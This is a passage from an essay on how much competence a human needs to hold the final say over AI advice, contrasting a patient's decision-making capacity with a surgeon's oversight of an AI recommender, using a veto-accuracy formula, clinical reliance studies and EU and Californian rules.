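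Participants ended up agreeing with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but in nine of those they had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched people's own first choices in only 56 cases, or about 75%. Going by the choices that Sim and colleagues tabulate, answering yes for everyone in the first two scenarios and no in the other three would have matched 53. That rule was devised with the results already known, but the training still seems to have added little to what one could guess from the scenario alone.

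The nine changes of mind are the most interesting result, because the participants had just made their own decisions and the medical facts had not changed. Perhaps the agent reminded them of something they cared about and had overlooked. One participant said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Or perhaps they deferred to a fluent argument and would have done the same if it had supported the other side. Researchers could test this by randomly giving people with the same preferences opposite recommendations, each with well-written reasons. If most people adopted whichever recommendation they saw, the agent would be replacing their judgement, even though it appeared to be expressing it.

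The final say still belongs to the participants as long as they can disagree with the agent. Once a person has lost capacity, nobody is left to correct the agent, and its recommendation is a substitute decision. The agent then needs to meet the standards for a surrogate, who must know what this particular person wanted. Sim and colleagues cite research in which human surrogates misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases, and one participant described panicking at his mother's deathbed and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted. But the agent's record on 75 imaginary decisions doesn't show that it would do better.

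Some reasons are also hard to capture in a set of ratings. One participant, a widow, chose resuscitation in four of the five scenarios although she knew it seldom works. She wanted her children to know that someone had tried, so that they would not feel guilty. Her explanation would be very useful to whoever has to decide for her later. In England, section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act would require that person to consider it if she had written it down while she had capacity. A record of her own words would serve her better than an agent's yes or no, because her doctors and children could see what she cared about and judge whether it applied to what had happened.

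## A minimum standard for the human who decides on AI advice

Suppose Mr Doyle's hospital has an AI system that reads scans and records and recommends a treatment, and it recommends the bowel operation. The surgeon can still decline to offer the operation if she concludes that the recommendation is wrong, and Mr Doyle can still refuse it. Mr Doyle would suffer most of the harm from his own mistake, but a mistake by the surgeon would harm her patient, and she will judge hundreds of these recommendations a year.

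Mr Doyle has the final say about his bowel because it is his body, even if he makes the wrong decision. The surgeon has no such right; the hospital has her check the system's advice because it expects her to catch mistakes, so it is fair to ask whether she can.

### The four abilities with an AI adviser

Mr Doyle has to understand much the same things whether a surgeon or a machine recommends the operation. He doesn't need to know how the software works, but he should probably know that a machine produced the recommendation, because he might otherwise assume that somebody had considered his dog and his fear of hospitals. The surgeon needs to know more about the system. If its developers trained it mainly on patients in their fifties, it may overestimate how well a man of 79 with dementia will recover, and she is unlikely to suspect this unless she knows about the training data.

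Appreciation is harder to carry over. When the adviser is an AI system, a patient needs to recognise that the medical facts apply to him and that the advice may be wrong in his own case. "It's a computer, it doesn't make mistakes" would then count against him, much as "there's nothing growing in me" does. But Grisso and Appelbaum count a false belief against a patient only if impaired thinking or feeling causes it. Healthy people often trust machines too much, so under this condition Mr Doyle could overtrust the system and keep his capacity. That leniency makes no sense for the surgeon, because her overtrust harms patients just as much when no impairment causes it.

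An interview might also miss her problem. If an assessor asks whether the system can be wrong, she will say yes, but she may still accept everything it recommends on a busy afternoon. Even if she knows that one recommendation in ten is wrong, she can't identify the wrong one from the error rate alone.

Mr Doyle passes the reasoning test if his choice follows from his own reasons. The surgeon could pass the same test by saying, "I follow the AI because it's usually right." That is a consistent reason and often a good one, but a surgeon who always reasons this way will never catch a mistake.

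Mr Doyle expresses a choice by saying no. Whether the surgeon can do so depends partly on the hospital, because its software may not let her override the recommendation, or she may have only ten seconds to do it. She could be fully competent and still have no effect on what happens.

The four abilities are therefore a fairly good standard for Mr Doyle but a poor one for the surgeon. They also concern one decision at one time, whereas she has to stay alert through a long series of recommendations, most of which are right.

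### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a standard designed for her role. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things:

- causal power, meaning that she can change what the system does or what comes of it
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk
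- self-control, meaning that she can choose any course open to her and carry it out
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to do the job properly

An overseer whose stop button doesn't work lacks causal power. Someone who watches a fleet of driverless cars may lose self-control because the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have the first three and use them to reject the applicants he dislikes.

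The test for patients doesn't include the last condition. Mr Doyle may refuse the operation because he can't stand his surgeon, and she must still respect his refusal.

Competence is not one of the four conditions, but Sterz and colleagues think it helps a person gain and keep them, and that an overseer without it is unlikely to be effective. This explains why an excellent surgeon who has been awake for thirty hours is still competent but temporarily a poor safeguard.

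They also accept that effectiveness comes in degrees, and call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for her setting. They describe what to look for but don't say how much is enough. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, suggests that the answer depends on why the human is there. An overseer whose job is to prevent harm needs a good grasp of the situation and real power to intervene. Limited knowledge and influence may matter less if the human is there mainly to improve performance.

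### When a veto makes decisions more accurate

One way to set a threshold is to give a person a veto over the system's advice only if the veto makes decisions more accurate. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Take a choice between two options, one of which is right. Let *a* be the probability that the AI recommends the right one. The human rejects wrong advice at rate *h*, and mistakenly rejects right advice at rate *f*. With only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice ends up with the right answer. The final decision is therefore right in two kinds of case: the advice was right and she accepted it, or it was wrong and she rejected it. Added together, these give

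accuracy with the veto = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*

Without the veto, accuracy is simply *a*. The veto raises it when the mistakes she corrects outnumber the ones she introduces:

(1 − *a*)*h* > *af*

Dividing both sides by *f*(1 − *a*) gives

*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

Suppose a surgeon catches half of the wrong recommendations (*h* = 0.5) and rejects one in twenty of the right ones (*f* = 0.05). Her ratio *h*/*f* is 10.

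| Accuracy of the AI alone | Ratio she needs | Accuracy with her veto |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.905 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.9275 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.9455 |

Her skill is the same in every row. Her veto helps until the AI is right about 91% of the time, then does more harm than good. For her veto to help with a system that is right 99% of the time, she would have to still catch half its mistakes while rejecting fewer than about one in 200 of its correct recommendations. A hospital that adopted this standard would have to disqualify its overseers as it bought better software, even though their skill had not declined.

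A capacity standard depends on Mr Doyle's ability to understand an operation and weigh it against a stent, which stays the same when his adviser improves. If patients had needed to make decisions more accurate to keep their authority, they would have lost it to good surgeons long before anyone built an AI system.

Even for professionals, the formula is incomplete. It counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the AI recommends irreversible surgery, and following a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which delays the operation. The veto then reduces total harm when 10(1 − *a*)*h* > *af*. At *a* = 0.99, the surgeon needs an *h*/*f* ratio of only 9.9, so her veto is just worth keeping. The formula also treats *h* and *f* as fixed, although they may change with the system. The few mistakes a very good system still makes might be obvious to any surgeon or too subtle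 for anyone to notice.

The problem is more fundamental for Mr Doyle, because nobody can measure how often the advice is right without first defining what is right for him. If the hospital defines the right treatment as the one that gives the longest life, his refusal counts as a mistake, even though he has said he would rather die at home. If the hospital defines it as the treatment he prefers after hearing the facts, the recommendation can't be scored until he has decided, and he can never be wrong to reject it. His *f* is then zero by definition, so the test can't be used to assess his choice. It does apply to the factual parts of his decision, such as whether the stent is likely to block. He can be wrong about those, and his doctors should tell him if he is.

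### How clinicians handle right and wrong advice

Recent experiments allow rough estimates of *h* and *f*. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

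That is a large gain, but the published counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The physicians ended up wrong in about 10% of the cases the AI got right, and right in about 34% of the cases it got wrong. Their ratio was therefore a little over 3, and they needed 7. They would have done even better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

Much of the AI's influence on physicians came from its citations. When physicians began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. When the physician was wrong and the AI was right, physicians adopted the AI's answer 77% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they didn't. A careful overseer should check the sources, but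 finding apparent support in them made physicians more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar shortfall in ten datasets, four of them medical and the rest on tasks such as spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages imply an *h* of about 0.45 and an *f* of about 0.18, a ratio of 2.5, below the 3.3 needed. Much of the problem was that people stubbornly kept their own wrong answers, which is seldom mentioned by those who worry about humans rubber-stamping AI advice. Results varied between datasets, and in some of them people with AI advice beat the AI alone.

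Trials of AI-assisted diagnosis suggest the same conclusion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a later trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with an AI than with conventional resources, but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

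A study of sepsis shows how the situation differs when the AI is weak. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first compared a system's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. Overall, the recommendations were associated with better outcomes, but the advantage shrank or disappeared in several types of complex cases.

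Next, 228 American critical care physicians received up to six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments that an expert panel had rated. Physicians working alone chose a top-rated treatment 47.1% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a single AI recommendation. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time.

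The difference between 47.1% and 56.3% was not statistically significant, so the study doesn't prove that the advice helped. It does show that the physicians' decisions were far better than the advice they received. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment next to it on the scale, for instance by accepting the fluids but changing the drugs. These adjustments were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away, and an accept-or-reject formula leaves them out. Some physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, which a recommendation can do even when it is wrong.

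Sivaraman and colleagues also expected physicians to reason more independently if the system only listed options to consider or to avoid. The two groups given these lists chose top-rated treatments 47.9% and 42.9% of the time, no better than unaided physicians.

Teaching clinicians how AI systems fail may not be enough to protect them from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had six cases and could choose whether to use diagnoses from ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic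 reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free advice.

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may well have helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. However, the physicians received wrong advice in half their cases, far more often than they would from a good system, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of what would happen in ordinary practice.

Changing what clinicians see may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians with similar training, who used a newer ChatGPT with the same number of planted errors. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, which combined the ratings of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. These physicians still had to decide how far to trust the traffic light, so the experiment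 partly replaced the problem of judging one model with that of judging several others.

### Legal rules for overseers

Legislators have mostly written about competence in general terms. In the European Union's AI Act, the main provisions are Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As Sterz and colleagues quote it, the overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26*, and to give them the necessary support.

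Neither duty applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those products include medical devices, according to the National Law Review, so the later date would probably apply to a system that recommends operations.

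Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't avoid this restriction by paying someone merely to click "approve". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A person who nearly always follows the machine may therefore not count as a decision-maker.

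California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. The law deliberately places much stricter limits on denials by AI than on approvals.

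These texts refer to different kinds of competence. California requires knowledge of medicine, the AI Act adds knowledge of the system, and the GDPR guidelines stress the power to change the result. The experiments suggest that none of these is enough for reliable oversight. The dermatologists who lowered the AI's accuracy knew medicine, and the physicians in Pakistan had learned about the tool. None of the texts requires the human to improve on the machine's decisions or sets a measurable level of skill.

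Sterz and colleagues also find Article 14 uneven. It is specific about a stop button but vague about the overseer's understanding of the system. It covers over-reliance but not tiredness or poor motivation, and the system's output but not its input. Because its requirements apply only as "appropriate and proportionate", courts will have to work out what they mean case by case.

These rules do not apply to Mr Doyle, because they cover organisations and the people who act for them, and nobody has assigned him to oversee anything.

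### Where to set the bar

One answer is to keep the standard about as low as it is for patients, so that anyone who understands the recommendation, realises that it could be wrong, can give a reason and can state a decision keeps the final say. The case for this is strong for Mr Doyle, because he doesn't lose authority over his own body when a company releases a better model, and no hospital can disqualify him by citing its software's record. A low standard has some appeal for professionals too. If a hospital could remove surgeons for overriding the system too often, the ones who noticed its faults might be the first to go. But patients are free to be wrong because the decision concerns their own bodies, while the mistakes of a surgeon who barely meets the standard fall on people who never agreed to bear them.

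A second proposal, taken from the sliding scale, is to demand more of the human as the stakes rise. This works better for overseers than for patients. A patient can object that the assessor is judging her life by someone else's values, but an overseer is deciding for others, and society already sets higher standards for airline pilots than for cyclists. Expertise offers some protection against bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

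Even so, the most experienced readers got more than half of those cases wrong. In the sepsis study, the cases were complex and dangerous, and specialists working alone chose a top-rated treatment less than half the time. A standard that rose high enough to match the danger could have excluded nearly all of them and left the patients with worse advice, because greater danger doesn't make a better decision-maker available. The rule would also bring back the asymmetry between accepting and refusing if it were applied to Mr Doyle.

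Others would test the skill directly, giving a person the final say over AI advice only after they demonstrate appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues measured this by counting how often physicians who were wrong switched when the AI was right (64.3%), and how often physicians who were right held firm when the AI was wrong (64.6%). A hospital could set a minimum for both rates. Such a test comes closer than a licence or a training certificate to measuring what we want from an overseer, and a person could fail it by being too stubborn as well as too deferential.

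This standard is much harder to apply to one person than to a group. The 46 physicians saw 92 wrong answers, an average of two each, far too few to certify anyone. With a system that is right 99% of the time, an assessor would need about 2,000 ordinary cases to see how someone handled 20 mistakes. The assessor could plant errors instead, but people who keep meeting errors probably become more suspicious than they would be at work. Good scores also wouldn't guarantee that letting someone overrule the AI improves decisions. Chanda and colleagues place their physicians in the range of appropriate reliance, although the group did worse than the AI alone.

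Reliance also changes with experience. Someone who checks everything at first may stop checking after the system succeeds for a month, or may start ignoring it after too many false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They recommend measuring separately how people respond to a tool at first, how they respond once they are used to it, and how well they manage if it is taken away. A certificate based on one afternoon's test would cover only the initial response.

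The remaining answer is to rely on how the institution arranges the work instead of on finding a person good enough. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a human and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that is the decision, and if they disagree, a second human who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers calculated from decisions people had already made that this would beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 points on average. The gain was largest when the first human was a weak performer. Each person only has to be good at the task, not at judging machines.

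Institutions can also change the AI adviser. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed a system that learns where a particular expert tends to go wrong and which advice she tends to accept. It withholds advice that would probably do more harm than good. In their simulations, the system added more value than one built only to be accurate, but they have not yet shown this with experts at work.

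These arrangements cost money. The tie-breaker was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was wrong, the separate judgements did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice, because people judging independently often made the same mistake as the AI. The method does better than ordinary advice overall only because the AI is usually right. It also needs people who can do the task unaided, and they may lose that skill if AI does most of the work.

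*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how an institution could cause this without meaning to. In one example, a doctor can use three tests but greatly overrates the most informative one. An algorithm designed to minimize error on the current patient shows her only the other two, because her error is 0.0925 with those and 0.2525 with all three. But if she learns a test's true value after using it once, her error with all three then falls to zero, while her error without the best test falls only to 0.09. Over three patients, showing her all three tests already produces less total error (0.2525 against 0.2725). Real doctors learn more slowly, so the benefit would take longer to appear. Even so, an overseer's competence depends partly on what her employer lets her learn, which a fixed minimum standard doesn't take into account.

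Another objection is that shared decisions can leave nobody in charge. When a second human breaks ties, the first may disagree with the AI and be overruled, and the second may never see the case. If the patient is harmed, each can blame the procedure. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility, but only if each had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the harm.

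For professionals, institutional checks still look like the best starting point, along with a requirement that each person be good at the underlying task. The same people made better decisions in better arrangements, but even after training, they remained vulnerable to planted errors. An individual standard would then only need to exclude people who lack the relevant skill, or who cannot or will not pay attention.

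None of this applies to Mr Doyle's own choice. His hospital could ask a second surgeon, who hasn't seen the AI's recommendation, whether to offer him the operation. Once the hospital has offered it and he has refused, no one else has a deciding vote.
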